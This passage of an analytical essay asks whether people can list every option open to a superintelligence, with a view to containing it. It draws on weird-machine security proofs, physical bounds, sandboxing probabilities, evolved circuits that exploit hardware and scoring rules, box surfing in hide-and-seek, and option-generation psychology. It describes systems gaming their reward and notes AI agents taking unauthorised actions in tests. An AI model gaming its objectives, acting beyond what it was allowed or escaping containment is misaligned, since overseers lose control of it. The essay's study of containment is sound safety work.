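*The use of knowledge in open-ended systems* (2024) describes new possibilities with ordinary sets. It calls an observer's possibilities open-ended if the next moment's set includes something the current one doesn't. This definition can describe a new possibility, but it doesn't help the observer predict what it will be.

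Bugbee (2007), in *The Consequences of Metaphysics*, responds to an earlier version of the argument. Kauffman had once wedged his computer's power cord into a crack in his table so that people wouldn't trip over it and unplug the computer, and he argued that nobody describing the table beforehand would have listed this use. Bugbee replies that failing to predict something is different from failing to list the possibilities. We can't predict when a dripping tap will drip, but we know that the drops won't turn into elephants and that the answer will be a series of times.

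Kauffman also argued from very large numbers. A molecule containing 100 magnets that can each point up or down has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible arrangements. If every collection of arrangements counts as a property, there are 2 to the power of 10³⁰ properties. That is too many for anything in the universe to work through, but Bugbee points out that one short sentence can describe them all.

He thinks the real difficulty is purpose. The distance from the crack to the socket is just a number, and in principle a long enough string of numbers could give the position of everything in the universe, but we couldn't learn from it that the crack was useful for holding a cord. A list of every message a language model could send would likewise leave out what the messages were useful for. Bugbee thinks Kauffman's own arguments fail, but that the philosopher Charles Peirce offers better ones for the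 same conclusion.

If nobody can list every use of an object, a superintelligence can't either, so the lack of a complete list doesn't give it an advantage by itself. It can still surprise us with a single use that it has found and we haven't. The argument also doesn't imply that we couldn't understand the surprise. *Economic Opportunity and Evolution*, which Kauffman co-wrote, describes the possibilities in economic life as "unprestatable but nonetheless scientifically explicable", which would make them overlooked or unrecognised options rather than inexplicable ones.

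People's lists of options are probably much too short. *Lifeworld Analysis* treats the customary use of objects as a reasonable first approximation, but notes that people often improvise when customary methods fail. They might use a pen to fish acorns out of an exhaust duct, or straighten a car's bumper by driving it into a concrete wall.

*CreativityBench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems find new uses for objects, includes a prompt for listing six uses of each part of an object, excluding any too rare to be practically meaningful. This exclusion is sensible for a benchmark, but an observer who applied it would leave out many of the options most likely to surprise her.

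### What it takes to prove that a list is complete

Computer security offers a small example of a domain where someone has proved that nothing important is missing from the list. In *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, Dullien treats a program as an attempt to imitate an ideal machine its programmer had in mind. The ideal machine has only the states the programmer intended, but the computer running the program can be in many others. A bug or a hardware fault can put the computer into a *weird state*, which doesn't correspond to anything the ideal machine would do.

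The program may keep running in a weird state, applying its instructions to data the programmer never meant them to handle. An attacker's inputs then work like instructions for a new machine that nobody designed, which Dullien calls a *weird machine*. Nobody knows in advance how many states this machine has or what it can compute. Computer security also has a long record of people discovering options that experts had ruled out. Dullien describes several faults that many computer scientists thought attackers could not exploit, until someone proved them wrong.

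Dullien then shows that stronger claims are possible for a very simple program. It stores up to 5,000 pairs of passwords and secrets, and returns a secret to anyone who sends the matching password. He imagines an attacker who can pause the program at any point and flip any single bit of memory, except in seven protected cells. He wrote two versions of the program that arrange the pairs differently in memory. The more efficient version lets this attacker steal a secret. For the simpler version, he proves that flipping a bit gives the attacker no more advantage than 10,000 extra exchanges with the undamaged program would.

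That is a small advantage. Passwords in the program are 32 bits long, so there are about 4.3 billion of them, and 10,000 random guesses have about a 1 in 430,000 chance of including a particular one.

To prove this, Dullien had to specify exactly what the program should do, what would count as a security failure, how the computer works and what the attacker can change. He could then show that flipping a bit changes the stored pairs in only five ways. Three lead to ordinary states, and an attacker could get the same results without flipping a bit. The other two lead to weird states that don't reveal anything extra.

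The proof covers options nobody would have thought of individually, but only within its assumptions, which exclude an attacker who can flip two bits or bribe the computer's operator. Dullien considers such proofs extremely difficult for complex systems. Where a proof isn't possible, he recommends defences that detect large classes of weird states and quickly stop the program. He argues that defending against one technique is like banning one idiom in a programming language, because the attacker can usually express the same thing another way.

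### Bounds that don't need a list

Conservation of energy rules out a working perpetual-motion machine, so a patent examiner can reject a new design without knowing how it is supposed to work. Even someone who accepted Kauffman's view of the screwdriver could believe in such limits. Van der Merwe, in *Stuart Kauffman’s Metaphysics of the Adjacent Possible*, argues that Kauffman must also accept some constraint on what is possible, since he presumably doesn't think evolution could produce flying spaghetti monsters. Van der Merwe objects that Kauffman's theory doesn't explain where the constraint comes from.

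Entanglement can make a correct bound irrelevant, because a useful bound has to cover everything the object can set off. If someone drops a 100-gram screwdriver from two metres, it hits the ground with about 2 joules of energy, regardless of why she dropped it. But a typical car battery stores around 2 million joules, and if the screwdriver lands across the terminals, it can release much of that energy, which the bound on the fall doesn't include.

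Bounds from physics also depend on our physics being right. Yudkowsky presents a historical argument for doubt. People in the tenth century couldn't have listed all the options available in the twentieth, and he asks why we should be the first generation to know the true laws of the universe. One reply is that people have tested today's laws far more thoroughly. Kauffman and Roli write that experiments have confirmed particle physics and general relativity to the thirteenth decimal place. But Jeffrey Heninger notes in a post for AI Impacts that people have tested every theory only under certain conditions, and it may fail outside them. The chemist's claim about lead and gold is fairly safe because ordinary reagents stay well within tested conditions.

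The Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations in such a large and old universe, also provides some evidence about what is possible. Yudkowsky's example is faster-than-light travel. If it were possible, an older civilisation would have had a better chance of reaching us, so the absence of visitors is evidence against it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that faster-than-light travel is possible. If it is, she gives a 50% chance that some civilisation would have used it by now, and a 90% chance that we would have noticed such a civilisation. She expects to see nobody if faster-than-light travel is impossible, so seeing nobody should lower her estimate from 10% to about 6%.

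This is weak evidence, as Yudkowsky says, and it concerns only abilities we could notice from far away. We can't infer from it whether a superintelligence could find an unexpected way to persuade a person or get into a computer.

Heninger argues that chaos limits any intelligence, even in a game whose rules people fully understand. In his simplified version of pinball, a ball bounces without friction between three disks. Each disk has a radius *R* of 2 cm, and the gap *L* between any two is at least 5 cm. If the ball is off course by a small distance *d*, it hits the disk at a point where the surface is tilted by an extra angle of at least *d*/*R*. The bounce doubles this angle, so by the time the ball reaches the next disk, the error is at least 2*dL*/*R*, which is at least 5*d*.

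An error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, over 12 bounces, reaching 2.4 cm, which is more than the radius of a disk. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from aiming the ball much more precisely than the width of an atom, so Heninger concludes that no intelligence could reliably keep it among the disks for more than 12 bounces. Even short of that limit, making the launcher a million times more precise adds fewer than nine bounces.

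The calculation assumes that nobody touches the ball or the table after the launch, but real players can nudge the machine. In a chaotic system small pushes have large effects, so an agent that could measure the ball accurately and keep correcting its path might need very little force to control it. The limit holds for every way of aiming the ball, but it still depends on a complete list of the ways a player can intervene.

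A player can also win without overcoming the limit on prediction. Heninger himself notes that professionals catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at ramps that score points and return it safely, so they spend little time in the chaotic part of the table. In a comment on the LessWrong version of his post, *You can't predict a game of pinball*, a reader replies that control usually means avoiding such situations. Another reader, commenting on *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, similarly argues that an AI asked for a plan could choose one that doesn't depend on predicting anything unpredictable.

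AI Impacts adds that we can often predict a chaotic system's statistics even when we can't predict exactly what it will do. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts that chaos would limit a superintelligence, as it limits weather forecasts to about two weeks, but argues that this wouldn't stop it from outsmarting humanity. Chaos seems to give us good bounds on particular routes to a goal, such as bouncing a ball between disks, but much weaker bounds on reaching the goal by any route.

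### The one-in-three claim

Arbital says that real-world domains are usually rich. It also proposes assigning at least a 1/3 probability that any given superintelligence is cognitively uncontainable if its options are more complicated than those of a provability oracle. This gives "almost all" and "might be" a definite meaning, but the number doesn't come from a calculation or a count of cases.

This claim is compatible with physical bounds, since an agent can be uncontainable and still be unable to turn lead into gold. It is also weaker than it sounds, because plain uncontainability includes unpredicted choices, such as a chess program's moves against a novice. The 1/3 figure therefore isn't an estimate of how often options will be missing.

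If we did treat it as one, bounds would be more valuable. With a 5% chance of an unlisted 100-unit loss, the customer in the contract dispute had a highest expected loss of 12.6 units. With a 1/3 chance, the highest expected loss would be about 38.7 units. An enforceable cap of 20 units on all losses would reduce that to 12, even if the customer never learned what the missing option was.

Taken literally, the claim also makes the probability jump too suddenly. Suppose a provability oracle reported on two theorems instead of one, so that people saw one of four possible results. Its options would be slightly more complicated, but it is hard to believe that this would give it a 1/3 chance of being uncontainable. The estimate should rise gradually as the machine gains usable connections to the world, or as it starts to rely on laws that people understand less well.

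Yudkowsky seems unsure how high the risk is. He asks whether the highest reasonable probability of having contained an AI in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) with no rich output channels is nearer 20% or 80%. An AI might stay in the sandbox even if we couldn't imagine everything it might try, so this probability doesn't directly measure the risk of missing options. Still, the range is wide for one of the most restricted cases. His notes on rich domains suggest being conservative about which domains we call narrow, and flagging every argument that depends on an agent having few enough options for us to contain it.

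## Options that designers did not foresee in experiments

Researchers have run many experiments in which a program found an option its designers hadn't thought of. To grade these cases from an unpredicted choice to an inexplicable option, we can ask the same three questions about each:

1. Had the designers listed the option?
2. Would they have expected it to work if someone had shown it to them beforehand?
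3. Could anyone explain it afterwards?

If the designers had listed the option, only the choice surprised them. If they hadn't, the second question separates overlooked options from unrecognised ones. The third identifies options that may be inexplicable, although the lack of an explanation so far is weak evidence that nobody could ever find one.

For the second question, the designers see the design and get a one-sentence explanation of how it is supposed to work. As with the air conditioner's blueprint, nobody runs the design, and the designers can use only facts they already know.

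### A circuit with cells that led nowhere

Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997) describes a circuit that no person designed. It ran on a field-programmable gate array, a chip made of simple logic cells that a computer can rewire by loading a string of bits. Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of the chip, which took 1,800 bits to configure and so had about 7 × 10⁵⁴¹ possible configurations.

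The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This is easy with a clock or a few external components to time the input, but Thompson allowed neither. The cells passed on signals within a few nanoseconds, while the waves they had to time lasted about 100,000 times longer. Thompson reports that many people thought the task was impossible.

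He used an *evolutionary algorithm*, which repeatedly tests a population of designs and breeds the next generation mainly from the best ones.

1. The computer started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits.
2. It loaded each string onto the real chip, played ten half-second bursts of tone, and scored the circuit by how much its average output voltage differed between the two tones.
3. It copied the best string unchanged and bred 49 others from the higher-ranked strings, changing an average of 2.7 bits in each.
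4. It repeated this for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks.

None of the first 50 circuits showed any ability to do the task. After 220 generations, the best one mostly copied its input to its output. By generation 3,500 the output looked right on the oscilloscope, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100.

Thompson then held the outputs of individual cells constant to find out which cells mattered. Only 32 of the 100 did, and some of those had no wired path to the circuit's output. One of them sent its result nowhere, yet holding that result constant badly damaged the circuit's performance. Thompson suggests that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. Bird and Layzell later wrote in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* that the timing depended on a subtle electrical property of the chip, possibly stray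 capacitance.

Thompson had listed this option only in very coarse terms. He wanted the search to use any physical behaviour of the silicon that would help, but he didn't know which behaviour that would be. Engineers who saw the design would have had good reason to expect it to fail, because it didn't use the logic gates as logic gates and some essential cells looked irrelevant. They knew that neighbouring components can disturb each other, but they would have needed to model every piece of metal and silicon involved to work out that these disturbances would together produce a tone detector.

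The circuit therefore seems to be an unrecognised option. It is a milder case than the air conditioner, because the engineers knew the relevant laws and lacked only facts about one chip. The circuit did depend on such facts. When Thompson loaded the best design into a different part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Its output also became unsteady when he warmed the chip with a 60-watt bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows.

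### An oscillator that was really a radio

Layzell later tried to evolve circuits that oscillate steadily at 25 kHz. He gave the algorithm ten transistors and a board of programmable switches, but none of the capacitors that engineers normally use to set the frequency. Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so to get evolution started he also rewarded any strong output, even noise.

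Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency. But some circuits scored well without oscillating steadily. Bird and Layzell found that these circuits were picking up radio signals from nearby computers and amplifying them. The metal tracks on the circuit board worked as an aerial, and the signals were steady enough to pass a test that lasted only 2 milliseconds.

Layzell had guarded against interference from British mains electricity, which alternates at 50 Hz, by giving no credit for frequencies at or below 60 Hz. He evidently hadn't thought of signals from the computers. The radio was an overlooked option, because an electronics engineer who heard how it worked would probably have expected it to score well. Engineers know that loose wires pick up interference, and the scoring rule openly rewarded amplification.

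The ten successful oscillators are harder to explain than the radio. When the researchers replaced the transistors with nominally identical ones, the frequency changed by as much as 30%. Simulated versions of the circuit didn't oscillate at all, even with all the stray capacitance the researchers expected. The switches almost certainly mattered, but the researchers could measure only their inputs and outputs. Layzell got the oscillators he had asked for, but they worked in a way that he probably wouldn't have recognised and that he and Bird couldn't fully explain. Someone who looked only at the results would have counted the radio as a surprise and the oscillators as a success, although the oscillators are better examples of unrecognised options.

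Other circuits on the same board depended on laboratory equipment. Some needed the oscilloscope that was measuring them, because it gave them a path to ground. Others stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. These circuits worked again after reloading, whether or not the iron was on, but only if the computer set the switches in the original order.

### Surprises inside simulations

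Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because the experimenter has to decide in advance which outside signals can affect the circuit. That restriction removes one source of unforeseen options, but simulations still surprise the people who write them.

Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, published 32 accounts of such surprises from more than 50 researchers. They sorted the accounts into four rough groups:

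- scoring rules that rewarded something the researcher didn't intend
- bugs that nobody knew about
- solutions that went beyond what the researcher expected
- results that resembled something in nature

The first group contains the most obvious candidates for overlooked options. Suppose a researcher wants to evolve simulated robots that walk well, and scores them by how far they get before they fall over. A very tall robot could score well by toppling forwards. The researcher might not think of this option, but would understand it immediately on seeing it.

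An unknown bug is different, because the researcher lacks a fact about the code and might reasonably expect the option to fail. Such an option may technically be unrecognised, even if reading one line of code would supply the missing fact. The third group is probably mixed, since Lehman and colleagues mention some solutions that researchers had not considered and others that they had thought impossible. A researcher who thought a solution impossible may have had it on her list and crossed it off.

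In one of the best-documented cases, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek, as described in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*. The hiders earned a point when no seeker could see any of them and lost a point otherwise, and the seekers' rewards were the reverse. The agents could move, grab boxes and ramps, and lock them in place. They received no reward for using these objects, but each team's progress gave the other a new problem to solve.

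| Order | Team | Strategy | Games played before it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both | Running away and chasing | Early in training |
| 2 | Hiders | Building shelters out of boxes | About 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers | Using ramps to get into the shelters | About 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders | Moving the ramps away and locking them | About 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers | "Surfing" on boxes | About 380 million |
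| 6 | Hiders | Locking all the boxes before building | After box surfing |

Baker and colleagues expected the fourth strategy to be the last, so they had probably foreseen something like the first four. They were surprised by the fifth, box surfing. A quirk of the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, so a seeker could bring a box to a locked ramp, use the ramp to climb onto the box, grab it and ride it to the hiders' shelter. The sixth strategy was a defence against box surfing.

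The researchers had written the movement rule themselves and would presumably have understood box surfing from a one-sentence description, so it was an option they overlooked. They also saw hiders leave the play area while shielded by boxes, and agents exploit inaccuracies in the simulated physics. The researchers may not have known about some of those inaccuracies.

Baker and colleagues then predicted that this environment would probably never produce more than six strategies, because the range of possible strategies was bounded. They may be right, but the range was just as bounded when they expected four strategies.

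### A disproof that few people had looked for

In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid does well at the right scale. For example, 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so if we shrink a grid until a distance of √65 becomes 1, every point far enough from the edge has 16 neighbours one unit away. Larger grids can use numbers that are the sum of two squares in more ways, but the number of neighbours per point still grows more slowly than any fixed power of *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better than these grids.

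In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its unreleased models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of *n*, the model found arrangements of *n* points with at least *n* to the power 1 + δ pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin showed that δ can be 0.014. That is enough to refute Erdős's conjecture, although *n* to the power 0.014 doesn't reach 2 until *n* is about 3 × 10²¹.

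We can treat the points of a grid as *Gaussian integers*, numbers of the form *a* + *bi* where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with a sequence of more complicated number systems that contain many more numbers of size 1. Each of these numbers gives a one-unit step from one point to another. Known theorems from algebraic number theory guarantee that suitable systems exist.

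*Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on all three questions. Thomas Bloom thinks that to find the construction, a good mathematician would have had to spend a lot of time on the problem, seriously try to disprove the conjecture, believe the grid was worth generalising, and know the relevant number theory. Few people would have met all four conditions. The mathematician Timothy Gowers had thought about the problem a little, and it never occurred to him to look for a counterexample. But the idea of using number systems of this general kind was not entirely new, so a few people may have had a coarse version of the option on their lists.

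Gowers also suggests a way to measure how far an expert was from finding a proof. Suppose the shortest useful hint is *k* bits long, and the expert needs time *t* to finish after getting it. An expert without the hint could try every hint of that length, so the difficulty is roughly 2ᵏ + *t*. Each extra bit doubles the first term, so a 20-bit hint is about a thousand times as valuable as a 10-bit one.

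Gowers's first two hints for this problem, to look for a counterexample and to generalise the best known construction, are very general. The third, which came from Sawin, is to try number systems of increasing complexity while keeping certain prime factors small. Even that might not have been enough. Gowers speculates that the full set of hints would be fairly short, because many of the ideas were already in the literature.

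If he is right, the construction was an overlooked option for experts in number theory. Daniel Litt, who knew this kind of number theory, soon convinced himself that the proof was correct, but he had the whole argument in front of him. A specialist in plane geometry who didn't know the number theory would have had to learn new facts first, so for her the construction would have been an unrecognised option.

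Others also attribute the result mainly to persistence. The Mathematical Association of America credits the model with assuming that Erdős was wrong and continuing to apply known approaches. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, mathematician Jacob Tsimerman says AI systems can spend longer in difficult territory without getting overwhelmed.

People could explain the proof afterwards. Alon and colleagues simplified it, although they don't know why the model used a slightly more awkward family of number systems than it needed. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* cites several papers that the disproof inspired, including one by Bloom, Sawin and two others that disproves the sum-product conjecture for real numbers.

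Computers have checked the proof too. *Beyond the Library* (2026) presents a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of an argument. That version has 14,831 lines, and a separate Lean version has about 33,000. Both assume the same two older theorems without proving them. Neither check required anyone to have expected the result, since Lean can reject an invalid proof however strange it is.

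### Results that are hard to grade

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by another unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

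International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the papers include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in theoretical computer science. Mathematicians have not confirmed the proof. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a version in Lean. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

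It is too early to judge most of these results. A Lean proof can show that an argument is valid, but not whether experts had considered the approach or would have expected it to work. Some arguments may remain unexplained for a while only because nobody has had time to study them.

The release includes a count of the problems OpenAI tried, which is rare in this kind of evidence. When the company announced ten results in August, the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that it hadn't said how many attempts had failed. Willison (2026) also mentions that Anthropic spent $100,000 using its Claude Mythos Preview model to find weaknesses in cryptography, and asked for findings that were "genuinely hard".

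A weakness can be very hard to find and still belong to a known class. Security researchers keep public catalogues of these classes, and a new example of a listed class is a surprise only if we count each flaw separately. A weakness that fits no known class would be stronger evidence of a missing option. Willison mentions the cryptographic weaknesses only in passing and doesn't classify them, so we can't tell from his account how strong that evidence is.

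AI agents have also taken unauthorised actions in tests. Such an action may still be on the testers' list, since people often forbid things because they have thought of them.

### How the cases compare

The answers below are judgements made in hindsight.

| Case | Listed beforehand? | Would designers or experts have expected it to work? | Explained afterwards? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson's tone detector | Only very coarsely | Probably not | Partly | Unrecognised |
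| Layzell's ten oscillators | The result, but not the route | Probably not | Partly | Probably unrecognised |
| Layzell's radio | No | Probably | Yes | Overlooked |
| First four hide-and-seek strategies | Probably | Yes | Yes | Unpredicted choice at most |
| Box surfing | No | Yes | Yes | Overlooked |
| Unit-distance construction | By few people, if any | Number theorists, perhaps with hints | Yes | Overlooked for number theorists |
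| October 2026 manuscripts | Unknown | Unknown | Not yet for many | Not yet clear |
| Cryptographic weaknesses | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Not yet clear |

Two of the eight cases probably involve unrecognised options, and none gives good evidence of an inexplicable one. But neither of the two is a clear example of strong cognitive uncontainability, because an evolutionary algorithm doesn't know any facts. It keeps whichever designs score best, and some of those depend on facts about the chip that the designers don't know.

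Of the systems in the table that we have enough evidence to grade, the most capable is the model that disproved Erdős's conjecture, and it produced an option that experts had merely overlooked. The two probable unrecognised options came from blind search with a few dozen cells or ten transistors. The domain seems to explain the difference. Mathematicians had written down all the rules the model could use, whereas Thompson and Layzell tested their circuits on real hardware, where effects missing from the diagrams could help. We therefore can't infer that a highly capable system working in the physical world would also produce only options that experts could recognise.

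### Weaknesses of the evidence

We can't use these cases to estimate how often options are missing. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Nobody counted the experiments that went as expected, so surprises may look more common than they are. They may also look less common, because researchers often treat them as a nuisance, fix the bug and start again without reporting them. We don't know which bias is larger.

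Most of the designers also left no record of what they had listed beforehand. Lehman and colleagues define a surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from expectations, which covers both an unpredicted choice and a missing option. They argue that researchers are well placed to report their own surprise, and that readers should allow for hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was more predictable than it was. That seems fair, but a researcher who remembers being surprised may not remember whether she had considered the option and dismissed it. Baker and colleagues did record that they had expected only four strategies, but they don't seem to have published a list.

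Most of these systems were also much less capable than their designers. Thompson's algorithm could only test and breed strings of bits, and the hide-and-seek agents needed hundreds of millions of games to discover box surfing. They found new options because they made far more attempts than a person would and had no preconceptions about which options were sensible. An agent that understood its domain better than its designers did might find more unrecognised options, or find the same ones sooner. The experiments give little evidence about which would happen.

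### A study with the lists written first

Researchers could fix many of these problems by writing down their lists of options before running the experiment. The study would need many unrelated tasks, some in simulations and some on physical equipment that can't do harm. Thousands of runs of a single task are not a substitute, because they may all produce the same few strategies.

1. Before any run, the designers and several outside experts separately list the options they think could succeed, including how each would work. They also estimate the chance that the system will find something else. A third party stores the lists.
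2. The researchers freeze the tasks, so that nobody can close a loophole after listing it. They decide how many runs to do and publish all of them, including the failures.
3. People who haven't seen the lists describe how each successful run worked. Two others then independently decide whether any listed option matches that description.
4. New experts see each unlisted option among nine similar designs that don't work, with an equally plausible explanation for every design. They try to pick out the one that works.
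5. Finally, the researchers explain the option to another group and ask them to predict what will happen if someone changes part of it.

Engineers guessing at random in step 4 would be right 10% of the time. If the engineers tested did no better than that with Thompson's circuit, we would have much stronger grounds for calling it unrecognised. If nearly all of them picked out Layzell's radio, then he merely overlooked it. Step 5 is a stricter test than asking people whether they understand. Someone who understood Thompson's circuit, for example, should be able to predict which of the apparently unconnected cells it needs.

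The study would also need a rule against vague entries, since anyone could write "the agents exploit a flaw in the simulator" and claim to have foreseen almost anything. An entry would count only if its author named a precaution that worked when the researchers tried it. For box surfing, locking all the boxes would have qualified.

Even a large study could miss rare cases. If an unlisted option succeeded in 5% of tasks, there would still be about a 5% chance of finding none in 59 independent tasks. The study would also cover only the systems available when it ran. Researchers could partly make up for this by asking people of different abilities to list options for the same system. If students missed many more of the successful options than professionals did, that would be some evidence of how quickly lists get worse as the gap in ability between the system and the people listing its options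 grows. But any conclusion about systems far beyond the professionals would still be an extrapolation.

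## How much a list of options leaves out

To measure how incomplete a list is, we need something to compare it with. Psychologists have either pooled many people's lists and checked how much of the pool each person found, or removed items from a list and checked whether people allowed for the missing ones.

### Two or three good ideas out of 25

*Research and Theory on Predecision Processes* (Gettys, 1983) describes an experiment on the parking shortage at the University of Oklahoma. Students played representatives on the parking committee and wrote down every solution they could think of, good or bad, with no time limit. The researchers pooled the answers, grouped variations of the same idea, and had people rate how useful each idea would be.

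The typical student listed 11.2 actions. Only two or three of those actions scored above 45, on a scale where the best action scored 100, while the pooled list had 25 actions above 45. About two thirds of the students suggested a multi-storey car park, which the student newspaper was discussing at the time. Only 7% suggested the top-rated action, improving the trolley and local transit systems.

The students might not have tried hard, so a follow-up experiment offered money. One group could earn up to $1.00 for each good action, another earned $0.50 for each action of any quality, and a third earned nothing extra. Paying for quantity helped a little, but all three groups still found only two or three of the good actions.

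The students also guessed how many good actions they had missed. Their median guesses were between 2.5 and 3, but the true number was at least 22. Gettys compares this unawareness to high blood pressure, which people can have without noticing. He suggests that the guess relies on the same memory processes that failed to produce the missing actions. The pool isn't complete either, since more students would have added more ideas. The journal article on this research is *An evaluation of human act generation performance* (Gettys, Pliske and colleagues, 1987).

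People are similarly overconfident about explanations. In another study, participants listed possible explanations and gave each a probability. Gettys's team pooled the explanations and applied the participants' probabilities to them, and the total was 5.04 instead of 1.

*Ability and Expertise in Act Generation* (Engelmann and Gettys, 1983) describes a group who did much better, 12 psychology graduate students who were asked how their department could keep attracting good graduate students. Each student worked until out of ideas, continued after a prompt, and then kept a logbook for a week. They averaged 26 distinct actions each, out of 180 in the group's combined pool. The week added only 2.3 actions per student, though the average student had missed about 150 that others thought of. Running out of ideas is therefore weak evidence that a list is complete.

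These students were far better at covering the broad categories of action. Nine of the 12 had ideas in every category, and the other three missed only one, which was the same for all three. A coarse list seems much easier to complete than a detailed one, but it is often less useful for preparing.

To find out whether expertise explained the difference, Engelmann and Gettys gave the graduates and 12 undergraduates a problem on which neither group was expert: a Canadian student has run out of money and isn't allowed to take a job. The graduates produced 213 ideas and the undergraduates 127. The graduates were also much better at thinking of alternative uses for everyday objects, so Engelmann and Gettys attribute the difference to a general ability to think of varied ideas. *The cognitive underpinnings of option generation in everyday life decision-making*, a later study of 157 people, also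 found that the ability to generate options is consistent across situations. The two groups differed much less in how many reasonable ideas they thought they had missed: the median guess was 4 among the graduates and 5 among the undergraduates.

### What people put under "all other problems"

A *fault tree* is a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into categories and subcategories. Engineers use fault trees to estimate risks they have little direct experience with, such as a reactor meltdown. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied a more familiar failure, a car that won't start.

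In a task described in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), three groups of college students imagined 100 trips delayed because a car wouldn't start, and estimated how many of the delays each kind of fault had caused. One group saw a tree with six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Each of the other two groups saw a tree with three of the named branches missing. The instructions warned everyone that the named branches probably didn't cover all the possibilities.

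Students who saw the full tree put 7.8% of the failures under "all other problems" and another 39% under the starting system, the ignition, and mischief. Another group saw a tree without those three branches, so they should have put about 46.8% under "all other problems". They put only about 16% there, and most of the difference went to the branches still listed. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail at all. Professional mechanics with an average of 15 years' experience were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students.

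Later researchers called this *pruning bias*. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate, but still didn't adjust fully for what was missing.

It is less clear why people make this mistake. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. The missing causes may not come to mind (availability). People may be unsure where a cause belongs, and put an ignition fault under "other engine problems" when there is no branch for ignition (ambiguity). Or they may trust the diagram, reasonably assuming that whoever drew it included the main causes (credibility).

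Either of the last two explanations could account for part of the effect, and neither reflects very badly on the participants. But people who had only sorted the faults differently would have no reason to think the car was more reliable. And trust in someone else's diagram can't explain Gettys's results, because his students wrote their own lists.

Both methods need someone who already knows the missing items. Pooling lists therefore helps with overlooked options but does little about unrecognised ones. If a hundred people in the tenth century had pooled their ideas for cooling a house, each would have found many they had overlooked, but nobody would have suggested an air conditioner.

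### The Good–Turing estimate

Statisticians can estimate the chance that the next case will be of a new kind without knowing what that kind will be. They divide the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of cases seen. The mathematician I. J. Good published this method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

Suppose a company has records of 200 security incidents, and 30 kinds of incident appear only once. A record picked at random has a 30/200, or 15%, chance of being the only one of its kind. If the same process produced all 200 incidents and their order doesn't matter, the latest incident was as likely as any other to be one of those 30. It therefore had a 15% chance of being of a new kind when it happened, and the next incident has about the same chance.

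Let *pᵢ* be the probability that a case is of kind *i*. The expected number of kinds that appear exactly once in *n* cases is the sum of *n* *pᵢ* (1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹ over all kinds. Dividing by *n* gives the sum of *pᵢ* (1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the probability that case *n* is of a kind missing from the *n* − 1 cases before it.

The same reasoning works for the 12 graduate students. Each had 26 distinct actions, which makes 312 in all, but the pool held only 180 different actions. At least 48 of these must have come from only one student each, because every shared action counts at least twice and the total would otherwise have been higher than 312. That is an average of at least four per student, so a thirteenth student like them would probably have added about four more actions, and perhaps many more.

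The estimate gives the chance that the next case will be new, but not how many kinds are missing or how much harm they could do. The company's 15% might be the chance of one kind of incident it has been lucky to avoid, or the combined chance of a thousand rare ones. The estimate also depends on how finely the company sorts its records. If it merged the 30 unusual incidents into five broad kinds of six each, the estimate would fall to zero even though the danger would be the same.

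Comparing two lists gives a rough idea of how many options are missing from both. Suppose one team lists 20 options, another independently lists 25, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's options. If it also found half of all the options, there are about 50, and the teams have missed 15 of them. But both teams will tend to find the options that are easiest to think of. This makes the overlap larger than it would be if all options were equally easy to find, so the true number missing is probably higher.

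### Why the estimate fails against a more capable agent

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that the next case comes from the same process as the earlier ones. If ordinary thieves caused all 200 incidents, we can learn little from the records about an intruder who knows far more than any of those thieves.

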